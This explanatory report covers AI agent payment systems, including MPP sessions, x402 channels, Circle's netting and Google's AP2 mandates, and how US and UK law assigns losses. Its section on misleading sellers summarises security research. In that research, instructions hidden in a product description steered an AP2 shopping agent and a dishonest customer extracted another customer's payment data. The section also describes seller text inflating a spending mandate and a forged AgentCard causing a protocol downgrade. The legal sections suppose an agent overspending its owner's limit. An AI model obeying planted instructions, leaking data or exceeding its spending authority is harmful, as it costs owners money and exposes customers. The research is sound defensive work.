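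### MPP sessions

MPP, Stripe and Tempo's protocol, has a version of a payment channel called a session. Tempo's *MPP Sessions* compares a session to a petrol pump that reserves money on a card before the driver fills up and charges the final amount afterwards. A session needs only two blockchain transactions, one to open it and one to close it, however many vouchers the buyer signs in between.

MPP's *Tempo* puts the network cost at $0.001 for each one-time payment and $0.001 in total for a session. At those rates, the research agent's day would cost $20 in network fees as separate payments or $0.001 as one session. But a seller that waits until the end of a long session to collect risks losing more if something goes wrong, and MPP's *Sessions* tells sellers to settle during the session.

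A seller can set MPP to settle after a certain amount of spending, a certain number of units or a certain time, whichever comes first. This handles sudden surges better than a fixed interval does. The sample settings are $10, 10,000 units and one minute. With these settings, the research agent would always reach the time limit first, so the seller would settle about 1,400 times a day, for less than 3 cents each time. The seller could drop the time limit and keep the $10 threshold, which the agent would reach every six hours.

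In x402 the withdrawal delay can be a day or more, but in MPP it is fixed at 15 minutes. If a buyer asks to close its session and the seller doesn't respond before the delay ends, the buyer can withdraw the whole deposit, including money it owes for services already delivered. The blockchain doesn't notify the seller of the request, and an idle buyer sends no messages that might prompt the seller to check. Sellers using MPP are therefore told to check all their open sessions every minute, or every five minutes if they have only a few.

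The buyer has to monitor sessions too, because they don't expire. If an agent crashes and never closes its session, its deposit can stay locked indefinitely. The buyer can limit the deposit in each session, but that doesn't limit total spending, because the agent can open another session when the first runs out.

### Netting many payments together

A channel works for one buyer and one seller. If the research agent bought from 200 sellers, it would need 200 deposits. Depositing a week's spending in each channel would lock up $280, and the agent could not use the deposit for one seller to pay another.

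Circle avoids this by keeping one balance per buyer and netting the payments, or adding up what each party has paid and received and moving only the difference. Suppose the research agent pays the data seller $40 in a day, and the seller pays a publisher $0.004 for each of the 4,000 documents it resells. The 24,000 payments reduce to three changes: the research firm is down $40, the data seller is up $24, and the publisher is up $16.

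According to Circle's *How batched settlement works*, the buyer deposits USDC once and signs each payment as in ordinary x402. The seller sends the signed payment to Circle, which checks it, locks that part of the buyer's balance and adds the amount to the seller's pending balance. The seller can then deliver immediately. Circle periodically calculates everyone's net balance changes and applies them in one blockchain transaction. The seller can withdraw the money only after that transaction.

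Circle locks the money before delivery, so the buyer can't spend it elsewhere, as it could after the basic x402 check. The seller also doesn't have to watch for withdrawals. Circle puts the smallest practical payment at a millionth of a dollar, compared with about a cent for payments that settle individually.

In exchange, both sides have to trust Circle's system. A program in a protected part of an Amazon server checks the signatures, calculates the net changes and signs the result. Circle says even its own staff cannot extract the signing key. The program on the blockchain checks that signature before moving money, but it would accept a wrong calculation if the protected program had signed it. Until the batch settles, the seller has only a pending balance.

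Researchers are working on versions for much larger volumes. *Bajillion* (2026) proposes a system meant to handle hundreds of millions of payments a second, far more than the 231,000 or so that a million research agents would need. It too would record only the net result of each period on the blockchain. The A402 design from Li and colleagues would combine the settlements of many channels and publish only the totals, partly for privacy. An ordinary channel shows the public which address paid which seller, and how much, so a competitor could learn where the research firm buys its data.

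### A cloud account with a deposit instead of a contract?

Payment channels resemble metered cloud billing in several ways. The seller counts each request, adds up the charges and collects the total later. These systems can look like cloud accounts with a deposit in place of a contract.

That is true of credit. Lohe, Ridgely and Papper note in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* that cloud companies have sold by the request for years, but only to buyers who sign up and get an API key. With a deposit, the seller can serve a stranger because the buyer has already put up the money.

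| Arrangement | What secures the seller's money | Payments for one day of the research agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cloud bill | A contract | One a month |
| x402, fixed price or "upto" | A signature, with no money set aside | 20,000 |
| x402 payment channel | A deposit for that seller | One deposit, plus shared claims and settlements |
| MPP session | A deposit for that seller | Two, plus any settlements along the way |
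| Circle's netting | A locked part of the buyer's balance | A share of one or more batches |

But a channel is closer to the prepaid credits that OpenAI and Anthropic sell than to a monthly bill. In some ways it is better for the customer, because the buyer can recover the unspent deposit even if the seller refuses to cooperate, whereas those credits usually expire and can't be refunded.

A channel also gives the buyer some control over metered charges. The seller can't collect more than the latest voucher allows, so it couldn't add $6 of unexplained usage to the agent's monthly bill unless the agent had signed for it. However, the agent's software signs automatically, so a faulty agent that repeats its requests will also sign a valid voucher for each one.

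The deposit can limit the damage from such a fault. At $2,000 a day, the faulty agent would use up a $40 deposit in 29 minutes and then stop. But x402's software tops up the channel automatically unless the developer prevents it, so the owner could lose this protection, just as a cloud customer can by turning on automatic top-ups.

A deposit doesn't replace the rest of the contract. Unlike AWS's agreement, the data seller's channel sets no notice period for price rises, so the seller could raise its maximum price between two requests. The agent would have to detect the increase and decide whether to accept it.

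Cloudflare has proposed the opposite arrangement, which keeps the account and drops the deposit. In *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, Allen, Whiteside and colleagues describe a deferred scheme in which the buyer signs a promise to pay with each request and the seller collects later by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. This is ordinary metered billing with signed requests, and it needs no blockchain. Cloudflare already does something similar in a private test called pay per crawl, in which AI companies pay to copy web pages. It charges each company's card or bank account once a day. For the research agent, the fixed card fee would be 30 cents a day, and the seller would never be owed more than about a day's sales.

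### Why earlier micropayments failed

Companies have tried to sell things online for pennies since the 1990s. DigiCash, founded by the cryptographer David Chaum, issued electronic cash and went bankrupt in 1998. The computer maker Digital Equipment designed Millicent for payments of less than a cent. Peppercoin, started by the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Silvio Micali, reduced fees by settling only a random sample of payments, each for a proportionally larger amount. None of the three became a common way to pay.

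Forrester's *Why Stripe’s Machine Payments Protocol Signals A Turning Point For Micropayments* attributes all such failures to the buyer being human. People have to stop and decide whether an article is worth five cents, and that effort can be a greater burden than the price. The computer scientist Nick Szabo made this argument in the 1990s and called the effort a mental transaction cost. On this view, agents remove the obstacle because they can pay $0.001 without hesitating.

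The effort of deciding is large compared with the price. If a person takes five seconds to decide and values their time at $20 an hour, the decision costs 2.8 cents, or 14 times the price of the research agent's average request. Systems like Peppercoin also reduced the fees, but people still didn't use them much, which supports Forrester's explanation.

But fees mattered too. Lohe and colleagues point out that below a certain price, collecting a payment cost more than the payment was worth. Asking people to approve tiny purchases one at a time failed, though they have long accepted very small metered charges for electricity and phone calls. With those services, people decide once to open an account and then pay a single bill, which avoids both the repeated decisions and the repeated fees.

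Agents remove much, but not all, of that effort. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues expect owners to set policies instead of approving each payment, and someone has to write those policies and check that they work. An agent's decisions also cost money. If an AI model costs $2 per million tokens and uses 500 tokens to decide whether to buy a $0.001 search, the decision costs as much as the search. So an agent can afford to think carefully about which seller to use, but not about every request.

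Forrester also argues that agents, unlike people, can't switch to a free alternative when they need a particular service. That may be true when the service is a company's own database, but an agent looking for a news story can often find another copy. An agent that compares prices tirelessly might even be harder to charge than a person.

Sellers also have to be willing to deal with agents. *Bajillion* notes that Amazon, which earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, blocks dozens of AI crawlers and agents from its site. A company that makes money from human visitors may not want to replace them with software that pays a fraction of a cent. When Cloudflare proposed its deferred scheme, websites on its network were already sending bots more than a billion "Payment Required" replies a day. Most went unanswered, which Cloudflare attributes partly to the lack of a common standard. x402 and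 MPP now provide one, but TRM attributes only a few thousand dollars a month on x402 to agents, which suggests that human hesitation was not the only thing holding micropayments back.

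## How can an owner limit and prove what an agent may spend?

An owner who lets an agent pay without asking first has to decide beforehand what it may buy. Sellers and banks then need a way to check each purchase against that decision, because a valid payment signature alone doesn't show that the owner allowed the purchase.

Suppose the research agent orders the $12 report at 3 a.m. The archive and the firm's bank may want to know which agent is asking, whom it acts for, what that person or company permitted it to buy, and whether this report falls within that permission. The signature on an x402 payment shows only that someone with the wallet's key, possibly a thief, agreed to pay the archive $12.

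### Which agent is asking?

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals mainly with this question. Visa launched it on 14 October 2025, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online comparison of payment protocols. As with Mastercard's Agent Pay, the agent signs its web requests. The shop checks each signature against a public key it trusts, so an impostor cannot pass as the agent just by copying its name. A genuine agent may still have misunderstood its owner, or be following instructions that a dishonest seller hid in a web page.

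Public registries are more open, because nobody has to approve a new entry. EIP-8004 is a proposed standard for recording agents' identities and feedback about them on a blockchain. On 3 August 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records across 26 blockchains. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the feedback, or about one record for every 20 agents. Base had 10% of the identities and 79% of the feedback, or more than ten records per agent. An agent without feedback may therefore be untrustworthy, new, or registered on a blockchain where feedback is rare.

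About 5% of the registered agents advertised tools that other agents could use. Jin and colleagues sampled 605 wallets linked to such agents and found that 445 (74%) had sent at least one transaction in the first seven months of 2026. Most of these entries therefore have a working wallet, but that doesn't show that the agent is honest, or even that an AI model runs it. Feedback is weak evidence too, since anyone who controls hundreds of wallets could use them to praise their own agent.

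A directory can also send an agent to the wrong place. Many agents publish an AgentCard, a file that lists their identity, web addresses and abilities, and the format doesn't require a signature. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that accepted a forged card whose address differed from the real one by one character. The agent then fell back to an older, less secure version of the payment protocol. Software that requires an exact match would have rejected the address.

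### AP2 with the owner present

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, addresses the other three questions and leaves identifying agents to other systems. It provides proof of what the owner authorised but doesn't move money, so payments can be made by card or stablecoin.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* (current version 0.2, April 2026) describes two kinds of mandate, which are signed records of what an owner permits. The Checkout Mandate shows the seller what the agent may buy. The Payment Mandate goes to the companies that handle the money, including the credential provider (such as a digital wallet) that holds the owner's payment details.

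If someone at the research firm were awake to buy the $12 report, the purchase would work like this:

1. The agent chooses the report, and the archive signs an order with the item and price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each includes a fingerprint of the order, a short code that changes if anyone alters the order.
3. The owner reads the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that no AI model controls, and approves them. The trusted surface then signs them.
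4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for this order.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the archive, which checks that the order is unchanged and starts the payment.
6. The archive's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and collects the money. The archive and the processor each sign a receipt.

The fingerprint links the payment to the item, which basic x402 payments don't do. A thief who stole the Payment Mandate could not use it for a different order, because the fingerprints wouldn't match. UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol that AP2 can work within, also requires the Checkout Mandate to include the seller's signature, so the buyer's signature covers the seller's promise.

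The strength of the proof depends on whose key signs it. An outside issuer can give the owner a digital credential, which the trusted surface uses to sign. Alternatively, the company that supplies the agent can sign with its own key after obtaining the owner's consent. The archive then has only that company's assurance that the owner agreed, so it has to decide which agent companies to trust.

AP2's designers concede that an ordinary checkout page can often serve the same purpose when the owner is present. The protocol is more useful when no one is there to approve the purchase.

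### AP2 with the owner absent

In this case the owner signs limits in advance. In AP2 these signed limits are an "open mandate", because they aren't yet tied to an order. The mandate includes the agent's public key, so nobody without the matching secret key can use it. When the agent finds an order that fits the limits, it signs a closed mandate for that order and presents both mandates together. In the table, "owner" includes an agent company that signs with the owner's consent.

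| Record | Who signs, owner present | Who signs, owner absent | Main contents | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Seller | Seller | Items and prices | Seller, before completing the sale |
| Open Checkout Mandate | Not used | Owner | Permitted items and sellers, agent's key | Seller |
| Open Payment Mandate | Not used | Owner | Limits on payments, agent's key | Credential provider, payment processor |
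| Closed Checkout Mandate | Owner | Agent | The order and its fingerprint | Seller |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Owner | Agent | Payee, amount, payment method, same fingerprint | Credential provider, payment processor |
| Checkout Receipt | Seller | Seller | Result and order number | Anyone settling a dispute |
| Payment Receipt | Payment processor | Payment processor | Result and payment number | Anyone settling a dispute |

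A card network may check the Payment Mandates too. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all these checks to run in ordinary code, even if the seller uses an AI model to talk to customers.

The agent can hide the parts of a mandate that a checker doesn't need. For example, an approved seller can confirm that it is on the owner's list without seeing the other names. If a checker can't evaluate a limit, it can reject the mandate and ask for the owner's direct approval.

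The mandates and receipts show what the owner signed and what each company accepted. AP2 doesn't settle the legal question of who then bears a loss.

### "Buy weather data, at most $5 a day, from approved sellers, until Friday"

When an owner gives an agent a spending instruction, the agent has to turn it into limits that the seller's and the wallet's software can check.

| Owner's words | Limit in AP2 | What software can check |
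|---|---|---|
| "Weather data" | A list of item IDs | Whether the item is on the list |
| "At most $5 a day" | A total budget, a maximum per payment, and a rule on how often the agent may pay | The amount, if the owner combines the limits correctly |
| "From approved sellers" | A list of sellers in each mandate | Whether the named seller is on the list |
| "Until Friday" | An expiry time | The deadline, once the owner has chosen an hour and a time zone |

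The daily limit is surprisingly awkward. AP2's budget is a total for the whole life of a mandate, so it doesn't reset at midnight. Its "daily" setting keeps payments a day apart, which rules out a second purchase on the same day. The owner could sign any of these:

| Payment Mandates | Purchases allowed | Most the agent can spend on Monday | Most by the end of Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with a $25 budget | Any number | $25 | $25 |
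| One, with a $5 maximum per payment and the daily setting | One a day | $5 | $25 |
| Five, each valid for one day with a $5 budget | Any number | $5 | $25 |

Only the last option does what the owner asked. It needs five Payment Mandates, though the agent can request approval for several at once. Developers can also define new kinds of limit, such as a budget that resets daily. But a checker that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed, so a new kind is useful only once wallets and payment companies support it.

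An item list limits the agent to exactly the items listed, so if an approved seller launches a better forecast under a new ID, the agent can't buy it. An order must also match the listed quantities, so an order for two forecasts fails if the mandate lists one. The check compares IDs, not the contents of the files, so the agent could still receive inaccurate or outdated weather data under an approved ID.

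The seller list has a similar weakness. Aviv and colleagues point out that when the named seller is a marketplace, the mandate may not identify the business that supplied the product or set its price. An owner who approves a marketplace in effect approves everyone who sells through it.

If the owner also asked for "good value", AP2 would have no matching limit. The owner could set a maximum of ten cents per purchase, which software can check. But whether a ten-cent forecast is worth buying depends on its accuracy, what other sellers charge and what the owner needs it for. The agent's AI model has to judge this, and nobody checks its decision before payment.

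AP2 also fits the research agent poorly. It records dollar amounts in whole cents, so a mandate can't include the price of a $0.001 search or a $0.006 document. The owner could instead sign a mandate for each day's $40 deposit into a payment channel, but this would prove consent only to the deposit and wouldn't show which of the 20,000 requests the owner wanted.

### Where to put the limit

A mandate protects the owner only if someone or something checks payments against it and refuses those that break it. The check can be made by the agent, a wallet or proxy that its payments pass through, the bank that issued its card, or the seller. A prepaid balance can also stop the spending by running out. The table assumes a limit of $5 a day.

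| Where the limit is | Example | Can a faulty or deceived agent exceed it? | Ten agents sharing the $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | x402's channel software, which lets a developer block automatic top-ups | Yes, if the fault or attack reaches the code that enforces it | Up to $50, if each keeps its own count |
| Wallet or proxy | Stripe's Link, which issues payment tokens with limits and an expiry date | No, unless the agent can change the limit or pay another way | $5, if the wallet reserves money before each payment |
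| Card issuer | Visa's agent tokens, for which the issuing bank can limit spending | Not by card, but it can run up debts that sellers charge later | $5 in approved charges |
| Seller | Google Cloud's spend cap on Gemini | Yes, during the delay or by going to another seller | $5 at each seller, plus any overrun |
| Prepaid balance | OpenAI's prepaid credits | Only slightly, unless automatic top-up is on | About $5 |

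A spending limit inside the agent is the easiest kind to add but the least reliable. If the only limit is an instruction to spend less than $5, the AI model may miscount or be persuaded to ignore it. Ordinary code that checks each payment before signing it is much better, and AP2's documentation suggests this approach for mandates. But an attacker who controls the computer the code runs on can change the code.

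A wallet outside the agent avoids this problem as long as the agent can't reach its settings. Mohammadkhani and colleagues' design keeps the agent's money in a blockchain program that enforces a spending limit, though they have not yet published test results. For the weather agent, a wallet is probably the best place for the $5 limit, because it can count purchases from every seller.

A seller's limit is still useful for services billed monthly, because the seller can cut off service before charging the debt to the wallet.

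### When many agents share a budget

A wallet can still let agents overspend if it checks new requests before recording the ones it has already approved. Suppose ten weather agents share the $5 and have spent $4.90 by the afternoon. All ten then request a ten-cent forecast at the same moment. Each request appears to fit within the remaining ten cents, so the wallet approves them all, and the day's total reaches $5.90.

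The wallet can prevent this by checking the balance and reserving the money in a single step. The first request then reserves the last ten cents, and the wallet refuses the other nine requests. Prepaid phone systems reserve credit for the same reason. If a purchase fails, the wallet has to release the reservation, or the agents will run out of available budget before they have spent it all.

AP2 has no budget that covers several mandates. An open mandate names one agent's key, so ten agents with their own keys need ten mandates, each with its own budget. The owner could limit the total to $5 a day by giving each agent 50 cents, but a busy agent may run out while an idle one has money to spare. Alternatively, one signing service could hold a single key and sign for all ten agents, but it would then be responsible for tracking their total spending.

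If the ten agents hold copies of one key, they can use the same mandate at the same time. Aviv and colleagues rated this risk 6.7 out of 10, and rated the risk of one agent reusing a mandate several times in a row 6.3. AP2's budget rule requires the checker to add each approved amount to a running total, but it doesn't require the check and the update to happen in a single step. Credential providers may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to.

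AP2 relies mainly on the agent's own software to prevent double spending. Its general rule forbids an agent to present an open mandate again until a checker has rejected the previous attempt. Taken literally, this would rule out the repeat purchases that AP2's recurrence setting allows, so the setting is presumably an exception.

### Tests with reused mandates

Several research groups have tested AP2, though never in a real shop. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied version 0.1 at eBay by simulating agents that presented the same mandate more than once or used it for a different task or seller. In the main test, with a sample of 5,000, a checker that looked only at signatures and expiry dates caught none of the misuse.

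The researchers then added two checks to a gateway between the agents and the sellers. One accepted each mandate only once, which stopped repeats. The other tied each mandate to a particular task, agent and seller, which stopped misdirected mandates, such as those used with the wrong seller. Neither check stopped both kinds of attack, but together they caught every attack without rejecting any legitimate request. Checking took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 requests a second.

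The scores of zero and 100% are unsurprising, because the basic checker couldn't detect a second use and the researchers designed the gateway to stop exactly the attacks they tried. The more useful result is that each check missed what the other caught. Version 0.2 has since added defences against reuse, so the score of zero doesn't apply to the current protocol. Neither check would stop the faulty research agent, which could sign a new, valid mandate for every repeated request.

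### Tests with misleading sellers

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested whether a seller could influence the agent before anyone signed anything. They built a shopping agent on version 0.1, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model in a setup with the owner present. They asked it for outdoor basketball shoes and hid instructions to the AI model in one product's description. The agent ranked that product first in all ten attempts with the hidden text and in none of the ten without it. In six of the attempts with the hidden text, the choice clearly contradicted what the customer had asked for, but the mandates remained valid throughout.

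With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 70%, and newer models may resist better. The experiment also measured rankings, and the owner still had to approve the order. That gave an attentive owner a chance to notice the wrong shoes, which an owner would not have if the agent bought them while the owner was asleep.

The same study tested a dishonest customer who tried to get other people's payment details from the agent. The agent exposed another customer's data in two of ten attempts. A signed mandate can't prevent this, because the leak happens while the agent is gathering information for the purchase.

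AP2 is built on the assumption that nobody can reliably stop misleading text from influencing an AI model, so it relies on the owner's limits to contain the damage. If a seller deceives the weather agent, the owner can lose at most $5 a day, and only to approved sellers. This approach is sensible if the mandate states the limits the owner intended.

Aviv and colleagues showed how a seller might change the limits on an agent's spending. In their scenario, the owner asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The seller claims in its product information that checkout may need room for up to $80, and a badly updated part of the agent accepts this. The agent then drafts an open mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who receives the money. The owner sees the higher limit described as spare room for checkout and approves it, and the seller charges $80 with every signature valid.

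They recommend that ordinary code compare the mandate with the owner's original request. The approval screen should also show the exact maximum and warn the owner if the mandate doesn't restrict the payee. For the weather agent, the screen should display "$5" and the names of the approved sellers, but no explanation written by a seller.

In another demonstration, a fraudster's own agent supplied false information about the risk of a payment, and the payment companies skipped an extra identity check. The researchers recommend accepting such information only if an approved source has signed it.

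Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight of them as high risk. Eight outside experts each rated part of a sample of 25 threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings matched the original severity level. This suggests that the scoring method is consistent, but the ratings don't show how often such attacks would happen. The researchers found no complete public AP2 deployment, so they built their own test system. Their scanner for these weaknesses caught between half and all of the test threats, depending on how the agents were set up.

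### Who controls AP2 now?

Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that it would develop standards for agent payments, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. According to Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive, members from Visa and Mastercard chair the Payments Technical Working Group, which is doing this work. Both companies have their own agent payment systems, so they have a commercial interest in the result. A second group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how agents prove their identity and authority.

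FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the AP2 contribution as a foundation that the payments group will evaluate and develop further, so AP2 is not yet a finished FIDO standard. AP2's website still directs developers to the project's public code repository for the latest version. Version 0.2 is likely to change. Each mandate carries a version number that the checker's software must match exactly, so a seller with outdated software will have to reject mandates in a newer, incompatible format.

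## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly?

A signed mandate can prove what an owner permitted, but somebody still has to bear the loss when a purchase goes wrong. In the United States, the answer depends on the payment method, on whether the owner is a consumer or a business, and on what went wrong. Suppose a consumer lets a shopping agent spend up to $100 on wireless headphones. Any of these could happen:

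- A thief copies the agent's payment details and buys a $400 phone.
- The agent exceeds its instructions and buys headphones for $150.
- The agent obeys its instructions and buys a $90 pair that doesn't work with the consumer's phone.
- The agent pays $90 and the shop sends nothing.

The consumer's bank can't see the instructions the consumer gave the agent. In November, speakers at a banking conference discussed how banks might verify them, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

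### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits a consumer's losses when a debit card payment or electronic bank transfer is an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer". A transfer qualifies only if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

The thief's $400 phone purchase qualifies. If the consumer reports the theft within two business days of discovering it, they lose at most $50 and the bank bears the other $350. After those two days the maximum rises to $500, and a consumer who leaves a theft on a bank statement unreported for 60 days can lose everything the thief takes after that. According to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for US retail banks, the card networks voluntarily go further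 and charge cardholders nothing for unauthorised payments.

The $150 headphone purchase falls under an exception. A transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device", such as a card, code or other means of reaching the account. Under the official commentary, the consumer is "fully liable" when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave them. The consumer would therefore bear the whole $150, not just the $50 above the limit.

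This exception ends when the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account. If the agent overspends on Monday and the consumer notifies the bank that evening, the bank bears any loss from Tuesday on. Telling only the agent's provider would not be enough. The exception does not cover theft, because the victim never chose to trust the thief, and the commentary extends the same protection to people whose access device someone obtained by fraud.

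When an agent falls for a fraud, who bears the loss probably depends on who initiated the transfer. If a fake shop tricks the agent into revealing the consumer's bank login and the fraudster uses it to take $90, the fraudster initiated the transfer, so the consumer has a strong claim to a refund. If the fake shop persuades the agent to send the $90 itself, the agent used access that the consumer gave it, so the consumer probably bears the loss.

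Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it, with an exception for people to whom the consumer gave access. A "person" is a natural person or an organisation, so software does not count. If the agent is only a tool, the consumer initiated the payment. If the company running the agent initiated it, the exception applies because the consumer gave that company access. The consumer pays for the $150 headphones on either reading.

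The Consumer Bankers Association writes that the limits on consumers' liability "may not apply when agents are involved". The law firm Goodwin considers the matter largely settled between a user and their bank. In its view, a user who hands credentials to a human or an AI is responsible for what follows, unless the bank broke its own security procedures or had received notice that the user had withdrawn permission. The text of Regulation E supports Goodwin's conclusion but does not mention AI agents. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling chargebacks, treats the question as open in *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), and found no guidance on it from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation.

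The law seems unlikely to change soon. The bankers' association doesn't expect the government to act quickly and suggests private network rules instead, though its members would have to pay for any wider right to refunds. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has asked the CFPB to let consumers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected, Chargeflow reports.

Regulation E doesn't help with the incompatible headphones or the missing parcel, because the bank sent the right amount to the right shop. A consumer who paid by debit card can try a chargeback under the card network's rules, but one who paid by bank transfer has to pursue the shop.

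### Credit cards

Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. Its test of authority is broader than Regulation E's. A charge counts as authorised if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives the seller good reason to believe that the buyer may act for the cardholder.

If the consumer told only the agent about the $100 limit, the shop sees just a valid card token and an order for $150. Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers such a purchase. A mandate could change this result, because a shop that had received a signed limit of $100 would struggle to show it reasonably believed the agent was allowed to spend $150.

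Regulation Z also lets consumers dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The consumer must notify the bank within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The bank then has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve the dispute, and the consumer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. A dispute would normally recover the $90 for headphones that never arrived.

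The consumer might also avoid paying for the $150 pair or the incompatible $90 pair by refusing the parcel. After accepting the goods, the consumer can't use this procedure for complaints about quality. State law determines what counts as acceptance, and a downloaded report is harder to refuse than a sealed box.

Goodwin expects some consumers who regret a purchase to dispute it as a failure of delivery or acceptance. If the bank credits the consumer, the shop in practice bears the loss, and a shop with too many chargebacks may face penalties or lose its payment processor. Large shops can use contracts to pass this risk to the company that runs the agent, but smaller ones are less likely to have the bargaining power to do so.

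The research firm has fewer of these rights. The $50 limit on unauthorised use also covers business credit cards, although a bank can agree on different terms with an organisation that has ten or more employee cards. Regulation Z's right to dispute undelivered goods covers only consumer credit, so if the archive failed to send the $12 report, the firm would have to rely on the card network's chargeback rules.

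### Visa's October 2026 rules

Visa's rulebook now makes the cardholder responsible for what an agent platform does. The edition of 24 October 2026 deals with these platforms in section 4.1.23, and Chargeflow sets out its main parts:

| Part of the rulebook | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| 4.1.23.3 | The platform verifies the cardholder's identity and obtains consent before storing a card or acting on instructions, which must have an expiry date |
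| 4.1.23.4 | The agent uses only criteria that the cardholder set, pays with the token issued for the purpose, and passes the cardholder's details to the seller |
| 4.1.23.8 | An order confirmation remains available for at least 120 days |
| 4.1.23.9 | Cardholders can consent to repeated purchases, which continue until they change or cancel them or the consent expires |
| 4.1.23.10 | The cardholder is responsible for any actions of the agent platform |
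| 4.1.23.11 | Visa may disqualify a platform |

Visa's rules, as quoted in TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, hold the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". For the $150 headphones, this favours the shop and the bank. It does not necessarily prevent a chargeback for the missing parcel, since people who shop for themselves can also dispute non-delivery. The $400 phone remains ordinary card fraud because the purchase came from a thief rather than the consumer's agent platform. Visa's rules cannot take away a consumer's rights under federal law.

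An agent that spends $150 against a $100 limit breaks the rule that agents use only the cardholder's criteria. Visa can disqualify the agent's platform, but that doesn't return the consumer's money. The consumer could sue the platform for breach of contract or for exceeding its authority, and Goodwin sees these disputes as the main unsettled area. Courts would apply general legal principles to what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

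Goodwin also describes an agent that follows its instructions and still gets a bad result. It books a flight that meets every condition the user set, but the connection allows only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition, and the platform could answer that the user never mentioned connection times.

The existing dispute process collects little evidence of what an agent was told to do or why it made a purchase. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* found no dispute code for agent purchases in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides, and no place in the dispute file for the owner's instructions. When a cardholder denies making an online purchase, it says, the claim still goes through Visa's existing dispute category. If an agent books a flight, the order confirmation shows which flight it booked but not why it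 chose that one. The Paypers reports that Chargebacks911, which sells dispute software, recommends recording the owner's permission when it is granted and the agent's actions throughout the purchase.

Mastercard gives even less guidance. Chargeflow notes that Mastercard's principles for agent payments call for clear intent, secure credentials and an agent that others can verify, but do not specify who bears a loss.

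OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, avoids much of the problem because users approve each payment with a check such as a face scan. OpenAI also plans to offer purchases that users approve in advance, which would bring the problem back.

### American Express's promise

American Express has offered to cover some agents' mistakes itself. Fortune (2026) reported the announcement on 14 April, alongside a set of tools for developers. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets these conditions:

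- American Express issued the card in the United States, and it is a credit card.
- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer tools.
- The agent sent American Express a statement of the intended purchase that the cardholder had confirmed.
- The purchase departs from that statement.
- The cardholder has first tried to return the item, where possible.

The protection would cover the full price and any other reasonable charges that the mistake directly caused. If the confirmed statement set a maximum of $100, the $150 headphones would qualify once the consumer had tried to return them. If the shop refused the return, American Express would refund all $150.

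The incompatible $90 pair would probably not qualify, because the agent followed the statement it was given. American Express may also reject claims about instructions that nobody can verify, such as a request for the "best" product. A consumer who wrote "must work with an iPhone 15" would have a much better claim than one who asked for good headphones.

When American Express published these conditions, it described this as a future benefit and had not yet released the full terms or the list of registered agents. It also kept the right to change the terms at any time. But the promise covers a mistake for which Regulation E and Visa's rules mostly leave the consumer responsible. The agent has to send the confirmed statement at the time of purchase, so American Express could compare the claim with what the cardholder had approved.

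### Britain and the European Union

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer denies having consented, a record showing that someone used valid credentials does not necessarily prove consent. Payment companies usually bear the loss from unauthorised payments unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

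A British consumer whose agent bought the $150 headphones could therefore argue that they had consented only to purchases of up to $100. The bank could reply that the consumer had agreed to treat anything the agent signed as authorised. The result would depend on the agreement and on what the bank had shown the consumer.

In July 2026 the Treasury opened a consultation on whether the rules on consent, identity checks and liability need to change for agents. It acknowledged that existing rules "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI", according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments* (2026) explains that the government wants to move technical requirements into rules made by the financial regulator, the FCA, while keeping core consumer protections in legislation.

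Chargeflow reports that the consultation closed on 6 October and that the Treasury had published no response by 16 November. The UK government's *Payments Forward Plan* schedules the FCA's consultations and the new legislation for 2027 and 2028, so the current rules will probably apply to agent payments in the UK for at least another year.

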